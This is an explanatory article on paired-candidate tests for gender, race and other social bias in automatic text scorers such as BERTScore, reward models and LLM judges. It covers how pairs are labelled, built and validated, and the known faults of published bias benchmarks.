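# Paired-candidate tests for fairness in automatic scoring functions

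## What a paired-candidate test measures

A paired-candidate test checks an automatic scorer for social bias. A scorer is any function that takes a text, called the candidate, and returns a number or a verdict on it, such as a program that grades machine translations or a language model that marks job applications for an employer. The tester writes two versions of a candidate, identical except for a word or name that signals a social group ("she" in one, "he" in the other), runs the scorer on both, and subtracts one score from the other. If nothing about the task makes one version better, the difference should be zero. Many scorers also read a reference, which is a text, usually written by a person, that shows what a good answer looks like.

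Scorers exist because human judgement is slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues pointed out in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation of translation systems could take months and used labour that nobody could reuse. They offered their metric as an "automated understudy to skilled human judges".

Developers now rely on scorers to choose between systems. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, combined several learned metrics and LLM judges (language models prompted to grade text) to produce their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for those metrics. Developers also use scorers to select the texts a model learns from. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies one way of doing this, which is to keep a fixed share of a pool of responses according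 to score. A training algorithm can also adjust a model directly to raise its score.

A biased scorer can do damage in any of these roles. *BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which a biased metric gives higher scores to systems that reproduce its bias, developers deploy those systems, and their output may end up in the text that trains later ones. That loop is hypothetical, but there is direct evidence of damage when scorers are used for optimisation, mostly from work on images. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the starting noise of image generators to raise the scores from several image scorers. With one scorer, PickScore, the rate of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. With two others, a classifier labelled more than 80%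 of the images of Black subjects as White after optimisation. For text, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that standard reinforcement learning raised the overall quality of a model's responses but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

### How scorers work

The oldest family of metrics counts shared words. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the candidate shares with the reference, and penalises very short candidates. ROUGE, which is common for summaries, and chrF, which counts runs of characters, work similarly. These metrics handle paraphrase badly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

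BERTScore is an embedding-matching metric. It uses a language model such as BERT to turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For every token in the reference, it finds the most similar token in the candidate, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages the results. It then matches every token in the candidate to the reference in the same way, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages. MoverScore is similar but uses a different matching rule.

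Trained regression metrics learn from human ratings. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) describes BLEURT, in which BERT encodes the two texts together as a single vector v. The score is Wv + b, and training minimizes the squared error between this score and the human ratings. Any social bias in the ratings can therefore pass into the scorer.

Another approach scores a text by the probability that a model would generate it. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) adds up the log-probabilities that BART, a text-generating model, assigns to each token of the candidate given the reference, or of the reference given the candidate. A common version averages the two directions. PRISM does much the same with a paraphrasing model.

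The remaining families need no reference. Quality estimation metrics rate a translation from the source sentence alone. Some are neural networks built for the task, such as the CometKiwi models, and others use a prompt to get a score from a general language model. A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt to give the response people preferred a higher score. An LLM judge works from instructions, without special training. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests an LLM judge that grades contact-centre staff from transcripts.

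### The clerk and the chief

In one of Sun and colleagues' pairs, the reference describes a carpenter who made a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate replaces "the clerk" in that clause with "she", and the other replaces it with "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, so neither pronoun is more accurate. BERTScore gives the "she" candidate 70.14 and the "he" candidate 38.87.

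In another pair the reference reads "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because the chief was satisfied", and the pronoun stands for the chief. Here "he" comes out ahead, with 63.43 against 42.97. The other four language-model-based metrics in the study move the same way on both sentences:

| Scorer | Clerk: "she" | Clerk: "he" | Gap | Chief: "she" | Chief: "he" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
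| BERTScore | 70.14 | 38.87 | +31.27 | 42.97 | 63.43 | −20.46 |
| MoverScore | 59.00 | 28.68 | +30.32 | 49.76 | 57.12 | −7.36 |
| BARTScore | 71.17 | 61.59 | +9.58 | 52.83 | 74.22 | −21.39 |
| BLEURT | 66.06 | 44.85 | +21.21 | 42.26 | 63.77 | −21.51 |
| PRISM | 93.64 | 88.73 | +4.91 | 65.77 | 76.27 | −10.50 |

Sun and colleagues rescaled these scores so that each metric's lowest score on the dataset became 0 and its highest became 100. A gap of 31 points is therefore nearly a third of BERTScore's range on that dataset. The gap may not be large in raw units, since Zhang and colleagues report that raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow band. Sun and colleagues also chose the two sentences as striking examples. Over all 396 gender pairs, BERTScore's average gap, ignoring direction, was 6.99 points.

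Such gaps could affect how systems are ranked. On these two sentences, a system that writes "she" for the clerk and "he" for the chief would average 66.8 on BERTScore, while one that does the reverse would average 40.9. A system that always writes "he" would average 51.2, and one that always writes "she" would average 56.6. All four are equally faithful to the references, but the system that follows the occupational stereotype scores 10.2 points higher than the next best.

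Not every scorer's bias depends on the occupation in this way. Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, took image captions that mentioned only men, swapped the gendered words to make female versions, and scored both against references with no gendered words. BLEURT scored the male version higher in 90% or more of the pairs on each of two datasets, which had 340 and 203 captions. The average gap was small. On the larger set, male versions averaged 0.339 and female versions 0.325, using each caption's best score across the references. BLEU gave both versions the same score every time.

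### The equality under test

The standard behind these comparisons fits in one line:

S(candidate A) = S(candidate B), with all else fixed

S is the scorer, A and B differ only in the sensitive term, and "all else" covers the reference, the source sentence, the prompt and every other word of the candidate. This property is called counterfactual fairness, a name taken from a more demanding idea. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer considers charging more for red cars. Members of one race buy red cars more often but have no more accidents than anyone else. Changing a driver's race in the causal model changes the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price, even though the insurer never looks at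 race.

A paired-candidate test makes a much smaller change, swapping the word but leaving everything else that might go with group membership. A CV scorer that marked down applicants from women's colleges could pass a test that changed only the name at the top. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) carried the idea over to text in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, and acknowledge that swapping identity terms captures only part of counterfactual fairness. They also allow a tolerance, requiring |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, where x′ is the text x with one identity term exchanged for another. The contact-centre study makes a similarly limited claim, treating fairness as consistency under controlled changes to the text without claiming to test a causal property.

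Keeping all else fixed takes care with reward models. Demir and colleagues found that Skywork, a widely used reward model, scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned white or male people. But reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to every score under one prompt would leave the training objective unchanged. Part of a score gap between prompts may therefore be arbitrary. To compare two responses, Demir and colleagues rewrite the demographic words in one of them and score both under the same prompt.

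### From a gap to a charge of bias

A gap is only a number. To call the scorer biased because of it, a tester has to make four inferences:

1. The edit caused the gap.
2. The sensitive attribute caused it, and not some other feature of the edit.
3. The scores ought to have been equal.
4. The gap matters in use.

Randomness in the scores is the main reason to doubt that the edit caused the gap. BERTScore with a fixed model always gives the same texts the same score, so the clerk gap can't come from variation between runs, but an LLM judge may grade the same text differently each time. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a study of automatic CV scoring, uses variation between runs as the baseline for judging demographic effects. It also keeps all the other applicants' scores fixed when it changes one applicant's name or stated group.

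Even when the edit caused the gap, the group it names may not be the reason. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call every such edit a compound treatment, because changing "he" to "she" changes not only the gender but also the tokens, their frequency and whatever else the model picks up from the wording. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model, DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence without changing the gender changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. These rates don't show that the model was especially sensitive to gender, but they don't rule out gender bias either. A flip rate ignores direction, and gender swaps could push answers consistently one way while paraphrases scatter them. The same kind of comparison did find a clear gender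 bias when models guessed occupations from biographies, so the control doesn't make every effect disappear. Yang and colleagues studied models that answer questions and classify texts, but the problem applies equally to scorers. In Gao and Wan's captions, for example, every male version was an original and every female version was an edit, so the editing itself could have lowered the score.

Whether the scores should have been equal depends on the task, and measurement can't settle it. Garg and colleagues report a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Those two sentences should get the same score, but "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" arguably should not, because people use the former as an insult. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar divide in translation.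 If an English source leaves a person's gender open, masculine and feminine translations should get equal scores. If the source says "her", only the feminine one is right, and a scorer that gave both the same score would be wrong. It seems the clerk pair should get equal scores, since either pronoun fits.

A real and unjustified gap may still make no difference in practice. If every competing system writes "he", a penalty on "she" does not change their ranking. But a small gap can matter a lot when many scores lie close to a cut-off. Zaranis and colleagues scored matched English-to-Italian translations with the largest CometKiwi model and applied a typical data-filtering threshold of 0.8. The filter kept 75% of the masculine versions and 63% of the feminine ones.

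They then used the same model to pick the best of 50 machine translations of each sentence, across six languages. Their measure of how far masculine forms outnumbered feminine ones fell slightly, from 45.7 without reranking to 43.5, even though the model had preferred masculine forms in the paired test. With a smaller CometKiwi model, which had shown a weaker masculine preference in that test, the measure rose to 46.8. These shifts are small and may not mean much individually, but the scorer with the larger paired gap did less harm as a reranker.

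## Which pairs ought to receive equal scores

A score gap counts against a scorer only if the two candidates deserve equal scores. The tester must judge this for each pair, preferably before looking at any scores, by asking whether the sensitive term makes one candidate a better answer than the other, given everything the scorer receives. The same two candidates can therefore deserve equal scores in one item and different scores in another.

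### Three cases in translation

Translation offers the easiest examples, because the source text often determines whether two candidates should receive equal scores. Zaranis and colleagues include an English sentence about a person named Tymoshenko who has worked as an economist and academic. The Italian noun for "academic" has a masculine and a feminine form. Unless the English reveals Tymoshenko's gender, the two translations should receive equal scores, so the feminine score divided by the masculine score should be 1. If the English begins "In her thirties", the translation with the feminine form should score higher.

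For sources that settle the gender, Zaranis and colleagues count an error whenever the wrong form scores higher or the two forms tie. They then compare error rates between groups:

Φ = error rate on feminine sources / error rate on masculine sources

The ideal is again 1, but Φ can't be interpreted alone. A scorer that always gave both forms the same score would fail on every unambiguous item, feminine or masculine, yet it would get a Φ of exactly 1 and pass the test on ambiguous sources perfectly. Mistral 7B, a small language model prompted to grade translations, comes close to this pattern, with an average ratio of 0.996 on ambiguous items and errors on 74% of unambiguous ones. A test therefore needs unambiguous pairs as well as ambiguous ones.

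Sometimes the clue to a person's gender is in the preceding sentence, so the right label for the pair depends on what the tester gives the scorer. A scorer that receives only the current sentence should give both candidates equal scores, even if the full document makes the gender clear. If the tester also supplies the preceding sentence, the correct form should score higher.

Zaranis and colleagues also compare gendered translations of ambiguous sources with gender-neutral ones. They hold that the neutral version should ideally score higher, since it is inclusive and keeps the meaning, and should at least tie. Requiring at least a tie is easy to defend, because a neutral translation adds no information that the English lacked. Requiring a higher score depends on how much one values inclusive wording, and a tester who does so should say so. Neutral versions can also need more rewriting than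 a change of word ending, so these pairs are less closely matched.

### Sorting pairs when there is no source

Most tasks have no source sentence to consult. Demir and colleagues had none for their 2,582 pairs of language model prompts, so they sorted the pairs by whether both prompts call for the same response. The prompts in each pair differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male).

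| Label | Pairs | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both prompts should get the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability. Names and pronouns may differ. | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | The attribute changes what a correct answer contains. | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable. | Advice before a blind date |

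A pair is dependent if one version of the prompt is factually impossible, if the answer must list different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with domain experts. Positively framed requests are labeled invariant by default. Labeling a pair dependent requires citing the specific content that should differ, and pairs that remain undetermined are labeled agnostic. The citation rule seems most worth copying, because without it a tester could explain away almost any score gap after the fact.

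These labels describe prompts, so someone testing a scorer has to apply them to candidate responses. For an invariant pair, a response and its reworded counterpart should score the same. In the filmmakers example, changing "female" to "male" in the response would put a list of women under the wrong heading, so a good scorer should give it a lower score. Agnostic pairs are harder to use because neither equal nor unequal scores prove much. Demir and colleagues graded the responses to these pairs by both the invariant and the dependent standard, and found that their training methods beat ordinary reinforcement learning under each. Someone testing a scorer could similarly apply both standards and keep only the conclusions that hold under both.

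About a third of the pairs are not invariant, and requiring equal scores on those pairs would have no clear justification. That share depends heavily on where the prompts come from. All 82 pairs built from Wikidata entries about people are dependent, compared with 87 of the 1,144 built from HealthBench, a set of health questions.

The boundaries between categories are also debatable. Demir and colleagues treat as invariant a question about which Disneyland rides a male (or female) ten-year-old would enjoy, yet they give gift recommendations as an example of an agnostic request. It is hard to see what principle separates the two. They acknowledge that the labels encode contestable norms, and they plan to release the pairs without the evaluation rubrics to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth.

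### Swaps that change what a comment means

In toxicity scoring, swapping the group term in a comment sometimes changes the correct label, as with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. As a rough way to avoid these pairs, they concentrate on comments that human raters judged non-toxic, since most substitutions leave a harmless comment harmless. When a comment is toxic because it attacks one vulnerable group, nearly every substitution removes the attack, so the scores ought to differ.

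The original classifier had an average absolute gap of 0.140 on non-toxic comments and 0.241 on toxic ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the gaps on toxic comments may be correct, so the larger average doesn't necessarily indicate worse bias. The rule also includes some asymmetric pairs. For example, a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the swap changes the phrase to "white power".

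Garg and colleagues also trained a second classifier to give nearly identical scores to both members of every pair, whether or not the two ought to score equally. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one author judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric. The counts are small and rest on one person's labels, but they suggest that a good part of the lost accuracy came from forcing equal scores on pairs that should have scored differently.

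A pair can also receive equal scores that are both wrong. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term they trained on with the same placeholder, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" were both rated 61% likely to be toxic, up from 2% for the second sentence.

### When equal treatment is the error

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected cases where groups should be treated differently. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Their suite has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half.

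A clothing store that bans headwear at work might refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, such as wearing a hijab. If a tester took legal advice saying that the store may refuse the cap, changed "baseball cap" to "hijab", and expected an LLM judge to score both versions the same, the test would penalise the judge for correctly giving the second version a lower score.

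Facts settle that descriptive question, but the answer to a normative question depends on a value that the test's author has to state. In one normative question, two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model has to choose which man it would be more harmful to assume had not understood the discussion. Wang and colleagues choose the man in the wheelchair because they hold that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. Someone who rejects that principle would label the pair as equal. Wang and colleagues leave out tests that compare completions of "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", because the prompt doesn't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A scorer test built on those completions would have the same problem.

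They calculate two results for each set. Let A be the number of correct answers in the half where groups differ, and B and C the numbers of the two kinds of wrong answer there. Let D and E be the numbers of times the model singles out one group or the other in the half where it should treat them alike. Then:

Difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The second formula penalises a model that treats groups differently everywhere. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, two 2024 models, scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of these measures. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. Similarly, a prompt telling an LLM judge to ignore protected characteristics might remove justified score gaps along with unjustified ones.

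*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often can recognise the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Results improved across four benchmarks and ten models when the models were asked to identify the differences before deciding. If that explanation is right, a judge's failure on pairs with a relevant difference may depend partly on how the tester words the request.

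### Whether a changed word changes anyone's race or sex

Everything so far assumes that a tester can vary a sensitive attribute and hold the rest of the text fixed. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that this makes sense. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that researchers cannot detect discrimination just by measuring the effect of changing someone's race while keeping everything else about them the same. In this view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, which requires an account of what the racial category is and a moral theory of how people ought to be treated in light of it.

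Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, criticize the causal models behind many definitions of fairness. These models treat sex as a trait with separate effects, such as career goals or choice of university department, and assume that an analyst can change one effect without changing sex or the other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to treating Catholicism as a cause of Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, which are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics gave them up, the word would no longer name the same religion. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. On this view, changing "he" to "she" changes one marker of a social position, not the position itself.

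The usual reply is that the test was never meant to do more. Garg and colleagues note that they change identity terms in a text, not anyone's actual identity. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops the idea using an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs under stereotypically Black or white names. The experimenter leaves the category (race) unchanged and sets a signal of it (the name) to the value it would have had if the category were different. This works only if people read the signal as intended, so Bertrand and Mullainathan surveyed respondents and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American but were not perceived that way.

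Weinberger also argues against Kohler-Hausmann using one of her examples, a society where commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. Putting a cape on a commoner would show whether pedestrians defer to people they take to be Royals, even though it wouldn't make the commoner a Royal or explain why Royals have their rank.

This reply suits automatic scorers well. The carpenter sentence involves no actual clerk whose gender could be changed, and the scorer's only input is the text, so the effect of "she" on its score is well defined. But this effect reflects only the signal, not whatever else may distinguish writing by or about women.

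The reply doesn't remove the need for a moral judgment either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, point out that a racial cue brings other expectations with it. Suppose prosecutors read that a Black and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same, but it makes only the white suspect's presence surprising. The clerk pair is arguably similar, because "she" is the expected pronoun for a clerk and "he" is unexpected, at least in text that follows the stereotype. A tester then has to decide whether a penalty for being unexpected is part of the bias or a confound to remove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call choosing the relevant similarity "an irreducibly normative exercise". For the clerk the choice seems easy, since the faithfulness of a paraphrase has nothing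 to do with how many clerks are women.

Weinberger accepts much of this, including that holding qualifications fixed in a hiring test presupposes that an employer may legitimately consider them, even though past discrimination may have affected who has them. Weinberger also concedes that changing a signal, such as the name on a CV, provides no new way to separate race from class, so a lower score after the change could reflect either.

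The method works best when a few signals carry the information. Weinberger's difficult case is a restaging of a 2016 US presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the original words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't settle whether Clinton faced gender bias, because people read a smile differently on a man, and adjusting the smile would raise the same question about every other gesture. This difficulty is small for a pronoun in a one-line paraphrase but much greater for a personal statement or a letter of recommendation, because readers may judge the same boast or joke differently once they know the writer's gender.

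## Building the pairs

After deciding which candidates should score equally, a tester has to write or find them. Many studies reuse texts written for another purpose, so any differences the original writers failed to control remain in the test.

### Where pairs come from

The easiest way to build pairs is with a template, a sentence with slots to fill. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) gives the example "The situation makes X feel Y", where X is a person and Y an emotion. Every word outside the slots stays fixed, so accidental differences are rare. A few templates can produce thousands of pairs, and one benchmark gets about two million items from a single template. But the sentences are short and alike, so a result may hold only for that phrasing.

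Researchers wrote the WinoBias and Winogender sentences by hand to test whether programs link a pronoun to the right person. *BERTScore is Unfair* uses the WinoBias sentences as candidates and makes each reference by replacing the pronoun with the noun it stands for, which is why the carpenter example repeats "the clerk" so awkwardly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses Winogender to test reward models, with 240 pairs for each of three comparisons: female with male, neutral with male, and neutral with female.

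Crowdsourcing gives more varied sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) recruited American workers online and paid them at least $15 an hour. Each worker wrote a sentence that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, then copied it and changed only the words naming the group. Five other workers checked each pair, which was kept if at least three of the six people, including the writer, found it valid and minimally different. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,508 passed, covering nine kinds of bias. *BERTScore is Unfair* takes its five non-gender sets from these pairs and generates the references by rule. The sets range from 62 pairs (physical appearance) to 179 (race).

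Professional editing gives more control but costs more. For *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), annotators selected English Wikipedia sentences that mentioned people of only one gender and contained no first names, then wrote a version of each with the other gender. Professional translators translated the original from scratch but produced the second translation by editing the first, which avoids incidental differences in wording. Separate teams reviewed the work. Switching the gender can require several changes. In one French pair, "elle" becomes "il", two participles lose their feminine endings, and the nuns who taught the girl become monks.

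MT-GenEval's main test set has 600 segments, or 300 pairs. A separate set of 1,100 sentences suits translation scorers better, because each source comes with two translations that differ only in gender, one right and one wrong. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) reports that about half of MT-GenEval's sources also mention someone of unknown gender whom the annotators did not mark. A translator may have to choose a gender for that person too, and that choice may affect the score.

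*GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) presents a corpus of source sentences that leave gender open, with alternative translations. FBK, an Italian research institute, extended it into Neo-GATE, whose 841 test sentences each have masculine, feminine and nonbinary Italian versions that differ only in the gendered words. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) describes a counterpart for translation into English, with all-female and all-male versions and a neutral one where it reads naturally. Labels from one language pair may not suit another, because GATE counts a person as ambiguous only if their gender would change the translation. The "I" in "I am going to the market" therefore counts as ambiguous for Hindi but not for Spanish.

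Machine translation can do some of the work of building pairs. *ACES* (2022) takes an English sentence such as "The manager fired the baker", makes one version with "female baker" and one with "male baker", and translates both into German with Google Translate. It keeps the sentence only if a program detects the right gender in both translations. The German sentence with the female baker ("die Bäckerin") then becomes a source, with the "female baker" sentence as the right candidate and the "male baker" sentence as the wrong one.

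A language model can also write the pairs. Demir and colleagues had one model, Kimi K2.5, find the person each prompt was about. If the prompt already stated the person's race or gender, the model swapped it. If not, it wrote two versions, adding a short description to each. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that labelled the pairs, also checked that both prompts were natural, answerable and demographically valid. This produced 1,636 race pairs and 946 gender pairs. Adding a description to both versions avoids the imbalance in Gao and Wan's captions, where only the female versions were edited. But few people mention their race when asking for cooking instructions, so such prompts may be unrepresentative. The two models may also miss the same problems, which is a good reason for a person to read at least a sample of the pairs.

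### A swap, step by step

To swap the demographic words in responses, Demir and colleagues used fixed rules that are simple enough to copy:

1. Mark the text that must not change. This covers quotations, code, web and email addresses, and fixed phrases where the word doesn't describe a person, such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine".
2. Replace whole words from a list of opposites. For gender these include "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", "she" and "he", and "Ms." and "Mr." For race they are just "black" and "white".
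3. Make all the replacements in one pass, keeping the capitalisation. "Men and women" then becomes "women and men". Replacing "men" first and "women" second would turn both words into "men".
4. Use the neighbouring words to settle pronouns with two possible opposites. "Her" becomes "him" after a verb such as "gave" or before a word such as "tomorrow", and "his" otherwise. "I gave her the report, and her manager approved it" becomes "I gave him the report, and his manager approved it".
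5. Make the other forms agree, so that "himself" becomes "herself" and "the idea was his alone" becomes "the idea was hers alone".
6. Swap the result again and check that the original comes back.

The last check catches words that a second swap doesn't restore. If someone added "Mrs." to the list as another opposite of "Mr.", swapping "Mrs." twice would return "Ms." The check can't catch an error that the second swap undoes. If the protected list omitted "black coffee", the first swap would produce "white coffee" and the second would restore the original, even though the two versions in the pair would mention different drinks.

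The rules also change every listed word in the response, no matter whom it describes. In one of Demir and colleagues' examples, a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter. In another, a man's email to Mr. Smith becomes a woman's email to Ms. Smith. A difference in scores within either pair could come from the change in the recipient's gender. Demir and colleagues considered using a language model for the swap, but it would have had to run on every response during training and might have introduced demographic changes of its own. Both problems matter much less for a test set of a few hundred pairs, since the tester makes the swaps only once and can check each one.

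Swapping listed words leaves names and implicit cues unchanged. A letter that mentions a sorority still suggests a woman after every "she" has become "he", so the edited version contains conflicting signals and may lose points for incoherence. Some cues also have no opposite that a list could include. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that the prose of de-identified résumés still reveals demographic identity. Rewriting a text in another dialect, by hand or with machine translation, changes far more than one word.

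### Names as signals

Names are convenient because changing one can change a candidate's apparent race or gender while the rest of the CV stays the same. But a name may also suggest things the tester didn't intend. Names go in and out of fashion, so Dorothy probably sounds older than Madison. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists class, regional origin and immigration cohort among the other signals. It also cites the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis's finding that names commonly given by highly educated mothers signal race less strongly than those commonly given by less educated mothers of the same race. The tokenizer may also split an unusual name into more tokens than a common one.

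In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested what race and class the names in their hiring, lending and medical profiles suggested. The intended race was almost always clear, but perceived class varied with race. They therefore treat any gap as a response to everything the name suggests, including class.

How testers pick names can make this worse. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) starts from population records, keeps names shared by more than 1,000 people, and takes the 50 most racially distinctive names for each combination of race and gender. These names signal race strongly, but Gaddis's finding suggests that they may also differ in class.

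Pretested lists help with the first problem, whether people read the name as intended. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), raters guessed race and gender from the names in 198 filled-in templates. They were mostly right, but had more trouble with nonbinary names such as Ocean and some Black names such as Jada Williams. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 36 names generated by GPT-4o without validating them, and only three for each combination of gender and origin. The paper acknowledges both limitations. With only three names, a single odd one could noticeably shift a group's average.

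*Fairness Is Not Enough* reports asking each audited model to guess the gender and ethnicity behind every name, and all the models gave the answers the test design intended. This is a sensible extra check for an LLM judge, since the way the judge interprets a name affects the score. The check isn't possible for a metric such as BERTScore, which can't answer questions.

Pretesting names for race doesn't balance them on class. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, takes all its names from Gaddis's tested list. In one group of 18 names, 11 are in the top quarter for mothers' education and none are in the bottom quarter. In another group of 14, none are in the top quarter and two are in the bottom. The quarters are relative to other names of the same race, so these groups differ in more than race.

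Two designs deal with class more directly. *Exploring Gender and Racial/Ethnic Bias Against Video Game Streamers* (2023) uses typically White first names in every condition and signals ethnicity only through the surname, as in Robert Hernandez. This should reduce differences due to first names, though surnames may signal class too. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study set in Chile, uses ten class-neutral names for each gender. It then crosses gender with class, using high-status and low-status names for both women and men. A gender gap that appears at both class levels is unlikely to be due to a class difference between the names.

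### Faults in published sets

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four well-known sets for faults that would undermine them as measures of stereotyping. The title comes from a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, that begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. Four of the researchers labelled 100 random items from each set except Winogender, for which they labelled all 120 templates.

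| Set | Pairs in the set | Share with no fault | Share with no fault or only basic slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 2,106 | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 2,123 | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,508 | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by syntax | 792 | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 792 | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 120 | 58% | 59% |

These figures are compatible with Nangia and colleagues' report that about 80% of CrowS-Pairs examples passed their validation, because the two checks tested for different things. The crowdworkers judged whether a stereotype was present and whether only the group words had changed, while Blodgett and colleagues looked for about twenty kinds of fault, many of which the workers had no reason to consider.

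Not all of these faults matter for a test of scorers. One CrowS-Pairs item concerns a bet on a Scottish or an American horse. It doesn't test a stereotype about people, but its two versions might still deserve the same score. A grammatical error that appears in both versions also matters less, because it affects both scores. Faults are damaging when they make one version better than the other or change something besides the group. An editor who annotated the same samples separately found 16 pairs in the CrowS-Pairs sample that changed more than one thing. In 10 pairs, one version was implausible or contradictory, as in "Vince was rich so he had very little money". That sentence deserves a lower score than the version with "poor".

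Some pairs also compare groups of different kinds. Across all of CrowS-Pairs, Blodgett and colleagues found 18 cases where the writer replaced "poor" with "white", and 7 where the writer replaced "mentally ill" with "white". A score gap on such a pair mixes the effect of class or disability with the effect of race.

According to *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about its reliability. Researchers still use the older sets. For example, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests reward models on 2,123 pairs from StereoSet. The number and format of these pairs match StereoSet's between-sentences part, where Blodgett and colleagues found faults in every item they sampled.

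### Changing the wording

Even a faultless pair tests only one wording. Seshadri and colleagues took templates from four existing bias tests and reworded them by changing the tense, switching between active and passive, substituting synonyms or adding a few harmless words. They kept the words in the slots the same, and a small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions. All the models they tested were built on RoBERTa.

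For sentiment analysis, the original method uses a significance test to decide whether a template favours men, women or neither. The result changed for 13 of 40 reworded templates. Nine no longer significantly favoured men, three began to, and one switched to favouring women.

The largest reduction, 81%, came from a test of whether a model can recognize that one sentence neither implies nor contradicts another. For example, knowing that a doctor bought a bagel doesn't tell us whether a man bought one, so the correct answer is "neutral". The gender difference in the average probability of that answer was −0.037 with the original template and 0.007 on average across three rewordings. Changing the sentences from active to passive reversed the gender difference in the share of neutral answers, from −0.114 to 0.175.

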